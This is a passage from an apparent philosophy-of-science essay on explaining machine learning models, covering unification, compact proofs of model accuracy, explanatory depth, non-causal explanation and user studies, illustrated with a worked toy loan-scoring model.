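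Erasmus and Brunet grant that AI may not yet have a unifying theory like Newton's or Darwin's, but they think AI research already has some unity. They note that gradient descent, the usual method of improving a network in small steps, applies to many different systems. The ResNet-18 design can both sort images into 1,000 categories and grade breast tissue, and decision trees can approximate many different networks.

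These examples support their claim to different degrees. Gradient descent helps explain why a network has the weights it has, so it can be a premise in explanations of many networks. The decision trees unify much less, because the same method produces a separate tree for each network. Using one method on every network doesn't show that their behavior has a common cause.

A more general theory still seems distant. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability is largely qualitative and relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles or simple laws. It also suggests that researchers should do more to explain how internal mechanisms develop during training. Such an explanation could cover many networks with different weights.

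### When a network finds a general rule

In the 2026 conference paper *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn objects that both sides treat all networks alike. He compares networks to students learning arithmetic, who might memorize thousands of sums or learn one procedure that works for all of them. He argues that networks usually end up like the student who memorizes, with many separate solutions that each work for part of the task.

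Freeborn expects a network to learn a general solution only if something favours simplicity and the task has a simple structure that the network can represent. He argues that large networks have enough capacity to fit data piece by piece, and some can even memorize random labels. Training also makes small adjustments, which tend to reach piecemeal solutions before general ones. Once the network gives the right answers on its training data, the basic training goal provides little pressure to reorganize.

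Modular addition meets both conditions. The networks that progressed from memorizing pairs to using a general procedure were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and Freeborn reports that without weight decay, networks only memorize. By contrast, researchers studying arithmetic in large language models in 2025 found a "bag of heuristics", including units that respond when a number falls within a certain range.

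The experiment without weight decay is good evidence about these small networks. The comparison with language models is weaker evidence, because they differ from the small networks in many ways and we can't tell which difference is responsible. For example, language models learn arithmetic as a minor part of predicting text, and they often receive numbers broken into pieces.

Freeborn acknowledges that the parallel with Kitcher isn't exact, since a network doesn't derive conclusions from a body of accepted beliefs. He also asks whether a network has a unified grasp of its subject, which is closer to Prasetya's question than to the original one. The answer affects how well we can explain the network, because if it uses one procedure throughout, there is a short account of its mechanism to find.

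But a network's behaviour can be unified even if its mechanism isn't. The bank's list program looks up each of the 800 decisions separately, yet the loan rule yields them all. If someone alters one entry in the list, the rule fails, and we need the longer account of the mechanism to explain why only one kind of applicant is affected.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

An explanation that lets us derive much from little should save us work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure how good an explanation is. They use the explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs, then consider the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guarantee or both.

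"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but it requires no explanation of how the model works and would be infeasible for a large model.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined how the networks work. The networks attend much more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40, and copy the number they attend to. Because of the way these networks combine their inputs, a network that picks 50 from (10, 10, 50, 30), from (20, 20, 50, 30) and from a few similar inputs must also pick it from (10, 20, 50, 30). The resulting proof, which they call the cubic proof, therefore only has to check inputs with at most three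 different numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. It also calculates parts of the network once and reuses the results to save more work. Even shorter proofs rely more on the account of attention and copying. The table gives averages for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
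| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how knowledge of the network can strengthen the guarantee from a proof of a given length. Some parts of the network contribute almost the same amount whatever the input. If the proof treats their average contribution separately from the small variations around it, the guarantee doubles with no noticeable increase in work.

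Proof length differs from Kitcher's number of patterns. The proof that tries every input uses one pattern, running the network and checking the answer, almost 17 million times. Kitcher would count that pattern once, while Gross and colleagues count the work of every use. An argument can therefore be perfectly uniform and still save no effort by their measure.

A low guarantee doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad, because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices that determine attention, each simplification caused only a small error. But the worst possible combination of these errors was far larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Still, among proofs of similar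 length, they found higher guarantees for the networks that matched their simplified account more closely. This suggests that the guarantee partly reflects how accurate the explanation is.

Compact proofs can also help to settle disagreements. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to predict the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had proposed two conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed, and used it to build a fuller one that accounts for much of what the researchers on each side had observed.

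The proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone did not yield a useful guarantee. Because the guarantee must be valid even if the explanation is false, nobody can raise it by asserting that the network works well. The result is therefore good evidence for the fuller explanation of those networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or the proof may underestimate their accuracy.

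*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same approach to a layer that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained in their networks. It notes that Zhong and colleagues had described this layer in a similar network by trying every input, which compresses nothing. It instead explains the units as together approximating the area under a curve, much as one can estimate an area by adding up thin strips. According to Wu and colleagues, this explanation makes it possible to calculate limits on the network's error in time that grows only linearly.

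People have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in several layers with one shared set of features. The proof treats each feature separately, so it becomes less accurate when several features affect the same unit. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the features' combined influence on a unit. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model's activity almost as accurately. The remaining errors are still too large to guarantee anything useful about the whole model.

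### Scores for explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising, partly because the proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi helped develop them, but both researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a broader list of virtues for ranking explanations, drawn from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's account of laws.

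Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect unification and general laws. Researchers who search for circuits, for example, usually study them one at a time and pay little attention to parts that several tasks share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how they evolved.

They also try to define unification mathematically, beginning with what they call co-explanation:

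co-explanation = log (probability of all the data together ÷ product of the probabilities of each item)

All the probabilities are conditional on the explanation being true. The unification score is the average of this quantity over the data that might have occurred.

For example, suppose the loan model approves two applicants who both score 22. One explanation is that the model's threshold is either 20 or 25, with equal probability. Each approval then has a probability of ½. Since the same threshold applies to both applicants, the probability of both approvals is also ½, whereas it would be ¼ if the approvals were independent. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, so co-explanation is log₂ 2 = 1.

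Now suppose the explanation states that the threshold is 20. Each approval is then certain, and so is the pair, so co-explanation is 0. The unification score of the exact loan rule is also 0, although the rule yields all 800 decisions. The formula measures how much knowing one case helps us predict another when the explanation leaves some uncertainty, so an explanation that makes every case certain scores 0. The framework as a whole still ranks the exact rule higher for its accuracy, but the unification score doesn't capture what Kitcher meant by unification.

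Simplicity is hard to define too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of it: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Written out, the list of 800 decisions is much longer than the loan rule. But a short program can apply the rule to every input and print the list, so the list is nearly as simple as the rule by the third measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open question.

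They take another virtue from Deutsch, who thinks good explanations are hard to vary. In their version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve this score:

score = log (accuracy) − complexity

The loan rule is hard to vary. Raising its threshold to 22, as in the auditor's rule, makes it less accurate and no simpler, and adding a condition about hair colour makes it more complicated and no more accurate. But small changes can also fail to improve a shallow rule. "Granted if income is at least 39" is right on 600 of the 800 inputs, and no other income threshold does better. Replacing "income" with "income − 2 × debt" and 39 with 20 makes it right on all 800. Whether the shallow rule is hard to vary therefore depends on how large a change we consider small.

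## Whether causal criteria apply to a mathematical function

Unification depends on what we can derive from what, so it applies to mathematics as well as physics. Depth is harder to apply to a mathematical function, because Hitchcock and Woodward define it by interventions, which they define in causal terms. The loan model is a formula, and it would be odd to say that 30 and 16 cause their difference to be 14.

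We can set out the objection in four steps:

1. Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth applies only to causal relations.
2. A trained model is a mathematical function, whose output follows from its input by calculation.
3. When a result follows from a calculation, the numbers in the calculation don't cause it.
4. A model's input therefore doesn't cause its output, and the criteria for depth don't apply.

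### Why a model might be mathematics

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) argues that trained models are mathematical objects and, strictly speaking, contain no causes. This departs from his 2022 account of depth, which relied on Woodward's causal theory. He points out that textbooks define machine learning mathematically, as fitting a function to pairs of inputs and outputs. Someone who asks for an explanation of a model usually wants to know about this function, not about the electrical charges in the chip that calculates it.

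His other argument is that models are software. If a bank copies the loan program to a new computer and scraps the old one, it still has the same program. Several philosophers therefore treat a program as an abstract specification, which people create for a purpose and computers carry out more or less correctly. Suppose a faulty memory chip gets one binary digit wrong and turns our applicant's debt of 8 (1000 in binary) into 0. The computer would calculate a score of 30 and print an approval. We would say that the computer had malfunctioned, not that the loan model approves people with an income of 30 and a debt of 8.

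Buijsman's argument, if correct, most seriously undermines Wesley Salmon's account of explanation. Erasmus and colleagues used that account to explain the network that grades breast tissue. They traced signals from layer to layer, but a function has no signals to trace. Kitcher's account is hardly affected, since it never required interventions. Buijsman thinks we can also keep most of Woodward's theory if we stop calling the dependence causal. Others would rather keep treating it as causal.

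### A running program has causes

Our applicant's refusal was an event in which a clerk typed two numbers, charges moved through a chip, and a word appeared on a screen. If the clerk had typed a debt of 5, a different word would have appeared. Typing a different debt is an intervention in Woodward's original sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his approach counts explanations of computations as causal as long as they correctly describe how outputs vary under interventions on inputs.

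This reply lets us keep the criteria exactly as Hitchcock and Woodward wrote them. Our test of the loan rule on 800 inputs becomes a series of 800 experiments. But the explanation is now about a particular computer, and more things can make it fail. The score rule is wrong if the chip overheats, so we could deepen the explanation by adding the chip's temperature as a variable, which might interest an engineer but not our applicant.

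That drawback seems minor. As Buijsman says, a computer without bugs or faults gives the same answers as the abstract model. If we treat "the computer works properly" as a background condition, the details of the chip make no further difference to the decision. But the reply doesn't help with questions about the function itself, such as why it gives the same score to someone with an income of 20 and a debt of 3 as it gives to our applicant. The two scores would be equal even if nobody ever ran the program.

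### Experiments on activations

Researchers can also intervene inside a network. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California", it answered "Sacramento". Such experiments support mechanistic explanations because they show which internal steps the output depends on, even if they do not settle whether the network has causes. They also show the direction of the dependence. In the addition network, overwriting the stored sum changes the total, but overwriting the total does not change the stored sum.

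Someone who thinks models are mathematics can accept all of this. On this view, the researchers caused the site in the addition network to hold 9 when they made the swap, and the output is then 12 by arithmetic, since 9 + 3 = 12.

Woodward discussed cases like this in 2018. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with the bridges of Königsberg, a puzzle much like Blanchard's four islands. Building or demolishing a bridge can change whether the walk is possible. But the relation between the layout of the bridges and the possibility of the walk is mathematical, so the explanation counts as non-causal. If the same is true of a network, being able to set an activation doesn't make the activation's relation to the output causal. Philosophers disagree about whether computational explanations are causal, and some think they resemble the non-causal kind.

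So the experiments don't refute the objection by themselves. We could add that they take place on real computers, but that is the previous reply again, with the same drawback. Or we could accept that people can intervene on things whose relation to the outcome isn't causal, and ask whether depth still makes sense in those cases.

### Dependence without causes

Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, argues that interventions can reveal non-causal dependence as well as causal dependence. He calls this view "intervention liberalism" and the opposing view, that interventions reveal only causes, "intervention puritanism". One of his main examples comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. When Socrates died from drinking hemlock, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, however far away she was. Nothing travelled from him to her, so his death doesn't seem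 to have caused her widowhood. But she would not have become a widow if Socrates's friend Crito had knocked the cup from his hand, and nobody could have saved Socrates by changing her marital status.

Buijsman is sympathetic to this view and applies it to trained models. He finds that a change to a model's input can meet all of Woodward's conditions on an intervention if we leave the word "cause" out of them. He treats training in the same way. Some facial recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the faces in their training data had light skin. More representative data made the gap much smaller, so the accuracy depended on the data whether or not we call the data a cause.

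Questions about what would have been different are hard to make sense of in pure mathematics, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman borrows a proposal from other philosophers, who compare impossible situations by how similar they are to the actual one. We hardly need this for the loan model, because the function already has a value for an income of 30 and a debt of 5, and we only have to evaluate it at that input.

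In a later paper, Emmerson extends Hitchcock and Woodward's measure of depth to explanations in metaphysics. One of his examples is why Jeff Bezos is a billionaire. We could say that anyone with $182 billion is a billionaire, or that anyone with at least $1 billion is. If Bezos's fortune fell to $150 billion, he would still be a billionaire, but only the second explanation would cover this, so Emmerson concludes that it is deeper. The explanation is not causal, because having at least $1 billion is what being a billionaire consists in.

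The Bezos example has two small problems. If his fortune falls, the claim about $182 billion stops applying to him but doesn't become false. Also, neither claim covers a fall below $1 billion, the only change that would affect whether he is a billionaire. Writing "exactly when" in each claim fixes both problems. "Someone is a billionaire exactly when they have $182 billion" is wrong at $150 billion, while "Someone is a billionaire exactly when they have at least $1 billion" is right at every level of wealth. The range of invariance then ranks the two explanations correctly without referring to causes. It can rank the loan model's rules in the same way, since we needed only the formula to compare them.

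### Which way the dependence runs

Giving up causes makes it harder to say why explanations run in one direction. Someone who knows our applicant's income and score can calculate her debt:

debt = (income − score) ÷ 2 = (30 − 14) ÷ 2 = 8

In the same way, we can infer the default rate of 0.10 from the threshold of 20. Researchers can often recover training data from real models, even without full access. But the threshold doesn't explain why the borrowers defaulted, just as a shadow doesn't explain the height of a flagpole.

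Some philosophers reply that the input fixes the output but not the other way round. A refusal could come from any of 380 inputs, so there is no single answer to what the input would have been if the output had been different. Lange (2021) argues that several accounts of non-causal explanation, including Woodward's, fail to account for the direction of explanation. Buijsman discusses Lange's example of a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. Each child gets seven and two are left over, and from that result we can work out that she started with 23. Buijsman adds that some methods are designed to find the nearest input with a desired output. Once someone has chosen a measure of distance, "if the model had approved the applicant, her debt would have been 5" can be just as true as the reverse.

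Buijsman's own solution relies on a program's order of execution. Any computer running the loan program must have the debt before it can calculate the score, and changing the printed result doesn't change the debt. As he recognizes, it also matters that the program uses the debt to calculate the score. Order alone isn't enough, since a program may read the income before the debt without the income explaining the debt.

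This gives the right direction for ordinary questions about outputs. But Buijsman says we can rely here on the causal order in the computers that run the program, so his account isn't quite free of causes. To avoid causes altogether, we can appeal to the steps of the algorithm as written on paper. We are then explaining an algorithm and not just a function, which is only a set of input-output pairs.

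### Limits on every possible model

Some explanations of models don't involve any order of execution. Buijsman's example is a 2016 theorem about fairness. Applied to loans, it shows that, except in special cases, no model can meet three fairness goals for two groups of applicants at once: equal approval rates overall, equal approval rates among those who would repay, and equal refusal rates among those who wouldn't.

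Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, but only 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of the others. It then approves 40 + 5 = 45 people in group A and 16 + 8 = 24 in group B. To make these totals equal while keeping both approval rates the same across groups, the model would have to approve people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate, which would make it useless to the bank.

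This explains why a bank can't solve the problem by retraining its model. Neither the overall approval rate nor the other two comes first, so the order of execution can't give the explanation its direction. Buijsman concludes that different non-causal explanations probably get their direction from different sources.

The explanation still shows what the conflict depends on. For every possible model, the conflict disappears if the same share of both groups would repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that non-causal explanations often explain why something is possible or impossible, while causal ones typically explain why one possible outcome occurred instead of another. The first kind would answer "Why can't the bank's model be fair in all three ways?" and the second would answer "Why did it refuse me?"

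### Inputs that cannot vary freely

Even if we can apply the criteria to a function, a question about changing one input can be ambiguous, because inputs often change together in the world, as income and debt do when an applicant sells the flat she rents out. Suppose another bank's model uses an applicant's age and years in work:

score = 40 + 2 × years in work − age

The model grants credit if the score is at least 25. One applicant is 40, has worked for 10 years and scores 20, so the model refuses her. The table gives three answers to what would happen if she were five years older. The last assumes that the bank's typical 45-year-old applicant has worked for 18 years.

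| Reading of "five years older" | Age | Years in work | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her age changes | 45 | 10 | 15 | refusal |
| She works for five more years | 45 | 15 | 25 | approval |
| She is like a typical applicant of 45 | 45 | 18 | 31 | approval |

All three answers are correct about the function. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalizes age should change only the age, and will find that each additional year lowers the score by a point. The applicant should look at how her score changes if she keeps working, because that is the change she will see if she reapplies later. A manager who wants to predict how the model will treat older customers should use typical applicants, but the result doesn't show that age itself raises the score.

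How the variable changes matters here, as it does for the water in Hitchcock and Woodward's plant example. "Each extra year of age lowers the score by one point" is right if someone edits the age on the form, but wrong if the applicant grows older at work. We can correct it by adding a fact about her life rather than about the model, which is that a year at work raises both her age and her years in work by one. Her score therefore rises by 2 − 1 = 1 point a year.

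The nearest input with a different output can also be misleading. Räz says that people may ask for it because they want to know which change would take the least effort. If this applicant had worked for 13 years and were still 40, she would score 26 and get the loan. If the bank told her this, she might come back after three more years of work. But she would then be 43 and score only 23, so she would have to wait five years in total.

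Räz adds that asking whether the bank should use a different model may be better than asking how the applicant should change. A 60-year-old who started work late can't do much about either number, but he can ask why his age counts against him in the model. This is still a question about what would be different, but now the model changes instead of the applicant.

The function also has values for people who couldn't exist. A 25-year-old with 30 years in work would score 75 and get the loan. Ages from 20 to 59 and years in work from 0 to 39 give 1,600 combinations. Assuming that nobody starts work before 16, 630 of them are impossible, and the model approves every one. Suppose someone explains the model by the rule "granted if the score is at least 25 and the applicant didn't start work before 16". This rule is right about all 970 possible applicants and wrong about all 630 impossible ones,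 so its accuracy is 100% if we count only possible applicants and 61% if we count every combination.

In 2003, Woodward required that the change described in an explanation be a "serious possibility", not merely one that logic or physics allows. Kowalenko objects in *Manipulationism, Ceteris Paribus Laws, and the Bugbear of Background Knowledge* that we need background knowledge to judge what is possible. The loan example supports this objection, since the formula allows a 25-year-old who has worked for 30 years. We need to know about people as well as the model to decide which inputs to count.

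Whether to include the impossible inputs depends on the question. An explanation of decisions about real applicants should leave them out. A developer who worries about typing errors should include them, because a 25-year-old who has worked for 3 years scores only 21 but gets the loan if a clerk types 30 instead of 3.

### More than one kind of explanation

Räz accepts that there are several kinds of explanation in machine learning, because people ask about different parts of it, with different contrasts and for different purposes. But Räz warns against assuming that these kinds match philosophers' various theories of explanation, so that each theory is right about some explanations of models. Machine learning isn't the same thing as science or mathematics, so the fact that scientists explain things in many ways doesn't show that explanations of models must vary too.

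We have to justify each criterion for the kind of question we are asking. Fitting a philosophical theory doesn't make an explanation of a model good, because philosophers still disagree about which theories are right. The range of invariance works well for the loan model's decisions, where we can say which inputs count and check the rule on each of them. That doesn't show it is the best way to rank explanations of why large networks do well on new examples.

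Räz hopes that researchers will find a limited set of reasonable questions about models, a limited set of acceptable answers to each, and a clear account of why each answer is explanatory. He says nobody has identified these sets yet.

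## Whether an explanation can be good apart from its audience

Even a correct answer to a reasonable question can be useless to the person who asked it. Bob's formula for the whole image network gives the network's output for any picture, but Alice understands the network no better after seeing it. Yet we worked out the range of each loan rule without asking whether anyone could follow it. Some philosophers object that criteria like depth therefore leave out the point of explaining, which is to help somebody understand.

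### Páez's case for understanding

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that researchers should stop looking for scientific explanations of opaque models and concentrate on helping people understand them. He is replying to Erasmus and colleagues, who applied four philosophical accounts of explanation to the network that grades breast tissue. Páez thinks their claim that such networks are explainable is trivial if "the explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that somebody can give.

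His arguments for the second half of this claim vary in strength. He points out that Hempel did not count a list of particular facts as a law, and a description of a network's weights is such a list. He also notes that the four accounts explain single facts or events, while people often want an explanation of a whole model. Both points are fair, but they count only against those four accounts, not against Woodward's, which doesn't require laws and can apply to a whole function.

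Páez also argues that nobody can check whether a description of the weights is true, because many different settings of the weights predict equally well. But this shows only that we can't infer the weights from the data and the predictions. The hospital can read them from its stored copy of the network. If our applicant can't do the same, it is because her bank keeps its model secret.

Páez's positive proposal is more persuasive. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student correctly answers that rising carbon dioxide causes global warming but has never heard of the greenhouse effect. She knows the cause without understanding why it has this effect. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, says that philosophers of science have only recently given understanding a substantial role in their theories, because it is an even more difficult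 notion than explanation. Páez treats understanding as an ability to use what one knows, for instance to work out what would have happened if things had been different, or to repair a system. Researchers can therefore test understanding by checking whether people can do these things.

On this view, an explanation may be false in places and still serve its purpose. Páez recommends simple surrogate models, which only have to be "true enough" for the purpose, and he expects the standard to vary with the audience. Scientists may need a detailed map of causes, while a customer needs a small decision tree. One of his examples is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, about as complicated as the scoring systems doctors already use. It predicted about as well as one standard complex method and not much worse than two others. But the researchers built the list to predict strokes, not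 to imitate another model, so it is good evidence that a simple model can sometimes replace a complicated one, but not that it helps anyone understand one.

Hitchcock and Woodward rank explanations by how many what-if questions they answer correctly, and Páez similarly judges a person's understanding largely by how many such questions she can answer. The depth of an explanation limits what people can learn from it, although it doesn't guarantee they will learn it. If our applicant relies on the rule that she needs an income of 36, she will be wrong about 204 of the 800 inputs, however well she has grasped the rule. We also need a standard for when a surrogate is "true enough", and an obvious one is the range of changes over which it is right.

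### Judging a decision without the details

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli makes a narrower claim about explanations that let someone judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that a brief explanation that lets people predict what the system will do is often enough for this, without a complete account of how the network computes.

Zerilli compares networks with human officials. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. To judge the ban, residents need to know the two or three considerations that mattered most to the council's members, such as protecting local parks. Scans of the members' brains would be far less useful, despite being far more detailed. Zerilli thinks that people who accept brief reasons from officials should normally accept them from a machine doing the same job.

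Reasons of this kind usually mention beliefs and desires, and Zerilli adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we can apply such terms to machines whenever this helps us predict them. We can predict a chess computer much more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. Researchers also found that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If we describe this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, we can immediately see that the network's reason is bad, without knowing any of its weights. Zerilli doesn't hold that networks literally have beliefs, and he accepts explanations without such terms if they are equally brief and predictive.

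Zerilli calls an explanation "deep" if it describes a system's inner workings. His argument is about internal detail and does not apply to depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, since a short rule about inputs and outputs can have a very wide range. He also requires explanations to have some range, because they must predict outputs for new inputs at a rate "significantly better than chance".

That requirement is too weak for Zerilli's own purpose. The income rule is right on 74.5% of the 800 inputs, while always predicting approval would be right on 52.5%. Suppose the bank recorded our applicant's debt as 8 when it was really 4. With the correct figure, she would have scored 22 and got the loan. The income rule is brief and easily beats chance, but it leaves out debt, so it gives her no reason to check that entry. The score rule is almost as brief and includes debt. Zerilli also says that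 explanations of networks should predict no worse than the reasons human officials give, but he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict anything.

He allows that people sometimes need more. A medical system may find that patients with asthma are more likely than others to recover from pneumonia. The likely reason is that hospitals treat them more aggressively, and a doctor who doesn't know this can't judge a recommendation that relies on the correlation. An account of the network's calculations wouldn't tell her this about hospitals, but an engineer who has to repair a malfunction may need those calculations.

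The audience also affects which question needs an answer. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines a hiring model that rejects Nora, a competent job applicant. One can ask which of Nora's features led to the rejection, what the model would have recommended after training on different data, or why it represents her by those features at all. Kasirzadeh argues that a simple explanation of the single case is not enough when ethicists and policymakers also have to assess the system.

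This is a good reason to let the audience choose the question, but not to let it decide how good an answer is. Suppose Nora asks how different training data would have affected her. An answer that is right about many possible changes to the data is deeper than one that is right about a single change, whether Nora or a policymaker is asking. Kasirzadeh's Nora herself wants an explanation that is true, and would not be satisfied with one that merely makes sense to her.

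### Explaining without being understood

Erasmus and colleagues distinguish explanation from understanding. Drawing on recent philosophy, they hold that understanding something requires being able to explain it and also meeting a further condition that depends on the person, such as being able to grasp the explanation. On this view, people can explain things they don't understand, as students often do.

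Erasmus and colleagues treat depth in a similar way. Woodward offered his theory partly because it yields deeper and more satisfying explanations than the older accounts. They agree that some explanations are preferable to others, but deny that such merits determine whether a phenomenon is explainable. Hitchcock and Woodward could accept this, since they also separate the minimum requirement for explaining something from the degrees of depth above it. Páez would not, because he thinks a person can gain understanding from a strictly false model, and so without a true explanation.

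That disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Woodward's minimum requires only approximate truth, and a surrogate can meet it by being right about the actual case and one contrast case. Where a surrogate is wrong, people who rely on it will give wrong answers about the original model, so by Páez's test they understand that model less well.

Erasmus and colleagues also say that when an explanation is too hard, people "interpret" it, which means turning it into another explanation that is easier to understand. Sometimes this only changes the wording, as when someone replaces an unexplained variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue". At other times it narrows what the explanation covers. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so it returns 3 for both 3 and −3. If we are interested only in positive numbers, we can say that the output equals the input, which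 is simpler but false for negative numbers.

The two kinds of interpretation affect depth differently. Better wording leaves an explanation's range unchanged, while a narrower subject may reduce it. For example, narrowing the score rule to our applicant's current debt gives "With a debt of 8, you need an income of at least 36." She may find this easier to use, but she can no longer work out what would happen if she paid off some of her debt.

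Buijsman also leaves the audience out, though mainly for reasons of method. He sets aside people's background knowledge, and the exchange between asker and answerer, to concentrate on a logic of explanation that he thinks stays the same whoever asks. He accepts that ease of understanding may be important, but considers it hard to define without experiments. It seems right to separate the two questions. We can show without testing anybody that the score rule covers more cases than the income rule, but we would have to test applicants to show that they get more out of it.

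### Cognitive salience

Some rankings of explanations count ease of understanding. *Dissecting explanatory power* calls it cognitive salience and lists it as one of the five dimensions in which explanations can be better or worse. An explanation is more salient the more easily people can follow its reasoning and see what it implies and where it applies. Because this depends on how people think, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski expect psychology to have something to contribute. They mention, for example, that irrelevant details may help someone remember an explanation, as long as she can tell which ones they are.

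In *Explanatory Power*, Saatsi (2022) sorts the merits of explanations into two groups. Factive merits, such as depth, concern how much true explanatory information an explanation contains. Pragmatic merits, such as cognitive salience, concern how well people can use that information. An explanation can improve in one respect without improving in the other. A false simplification can even increase understanding if it loses a little information but makes the rest much easier to use.

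The distinction helps explain why the list of 800 loan decisions seemed a poor explanation although it was right on every input. On those inputs, the list and the score rule contain the same information, so neither is deeper. On Saatsi's view, the rule is better because it is easier to use, which is a pragmatic advantage. Knowles and Saatsi (2019) make a similar point about science in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, arguing that mathematics makes explanations more general only by making information about physical dependencies easier for creatures like us to grasp and reason with.

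Depth and salience can conflict, and in the loan model we can calculate when the deeper rule is the better choice. Someone who applies the income rule without mistakes gets 74.5% of the 800 inputs right. Someone who uses the score rule but gets one decision in ten wrong, perhaps because she forgets to double the debt, gets 90% right. The score rule, which is deeper, serves her better unless she misapplies it more than about a quarter of the time. If she only deals with people who have a debt of 8, the income rule is always right, so even occasional mistakes with the score rule make it the worse choice.

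How often people misapply an explanation is something only experiments can tell us.

### Experiments with users

Páez and Buijsman both rely on a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people received a system's advice about doses of insulin. Some participants got a rule with each piece of advice, for example that the system would have recommended a normal dose if the person had drunk no more than one unit of alcohol. Others got two example cases that would have led to different advice, with the most relevant variable highlighted. According to Páez, the researchers then asked participants to identify the factor that had determined the advice in a given situation, and to predict what the system would advise in new situations.

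People given examples did no better at either task than people given no explanation. The rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice. Páez describes the methods in this experiment as global, which would make the failure surprising. According to Buijsman, however, each rule applied to a single decision, and van der Waa and colleagues suspected that the rules were too narrow to help with other situations. The rule about alcohol supports Buijsman's description, because people couldn't use it to predict what the system would advise someone who had drunk nothing but had just exercised.

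Also in 2021, Chromik and colleagues studied how people learn from a collection of local explanations based on Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP. Buijsman reports that people generalized from the individual explanations, but usually incorrectly. The study's title refers to the "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' name for people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do.

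Saliency maps did little better in a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues. The researchers showed people maps of what an image network had relied on and found that the maps gave "very limited help" in predicting the network's output for new images.

The most encouraging result for rules comes from an older study, in which Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared several kinds of explanation of a system's behaviour. Páez reports that rules from a decision tree led to better understanding and more trust than counterfactual explanations did. Buijsman adds that people predicted the system's behaviour best when they had rules for why it produced an output, or for why it didn't produce a different one. Rules therefore seem to have helped with prediction in this study, unlike in the insulin experiment.

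Researchers could have more results like these if they tested their methods on people more often. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36 of them (31%) included a user study. All of these experiments predate today's chatbots. Someone who can ask a chatbot follow-up questions may generalize better than someone who gets a fixed set of explanations, or may become more confident in the wrong rule.

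### Depth or presentation

Narrow explanations left people unable to predict new cases, but this doesn't clearly support depth, because the experiments compared types of explanation that differ in several ways at once. In the insulin experiment, the rule stated the factor and its threshold in one sentence, whereas the examples only highlighted the factor in two separate cases. The rules may have helped people identify the deciding factor only because they were easier to read. Their narrow range could well be why they didn't help with prediction, but neither explanation group received a wider rule. Chromik and colleagues' study of local explanations leaves a similar question open, because people might also have misapplied a correct general rule.

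To separate depth from presentation, we need explanations that are equally long and equally complicated but have different ranges. The loan model provides a suitable pair, if we call income A and debt B:

granted if A − 2 × B is at least 20

granted if A + 2 × B is at least 52

The letters need to be neutral because people know that debt usually counts against borrowers and would otherwise distrust the rule with the plus sign. When B is 8, both rules require A to be at least 36, so both are right about all 40 cases. Over all 800 inputs, the rule with the minus sign is always right, while the rule with the plus sign is right about only 404.

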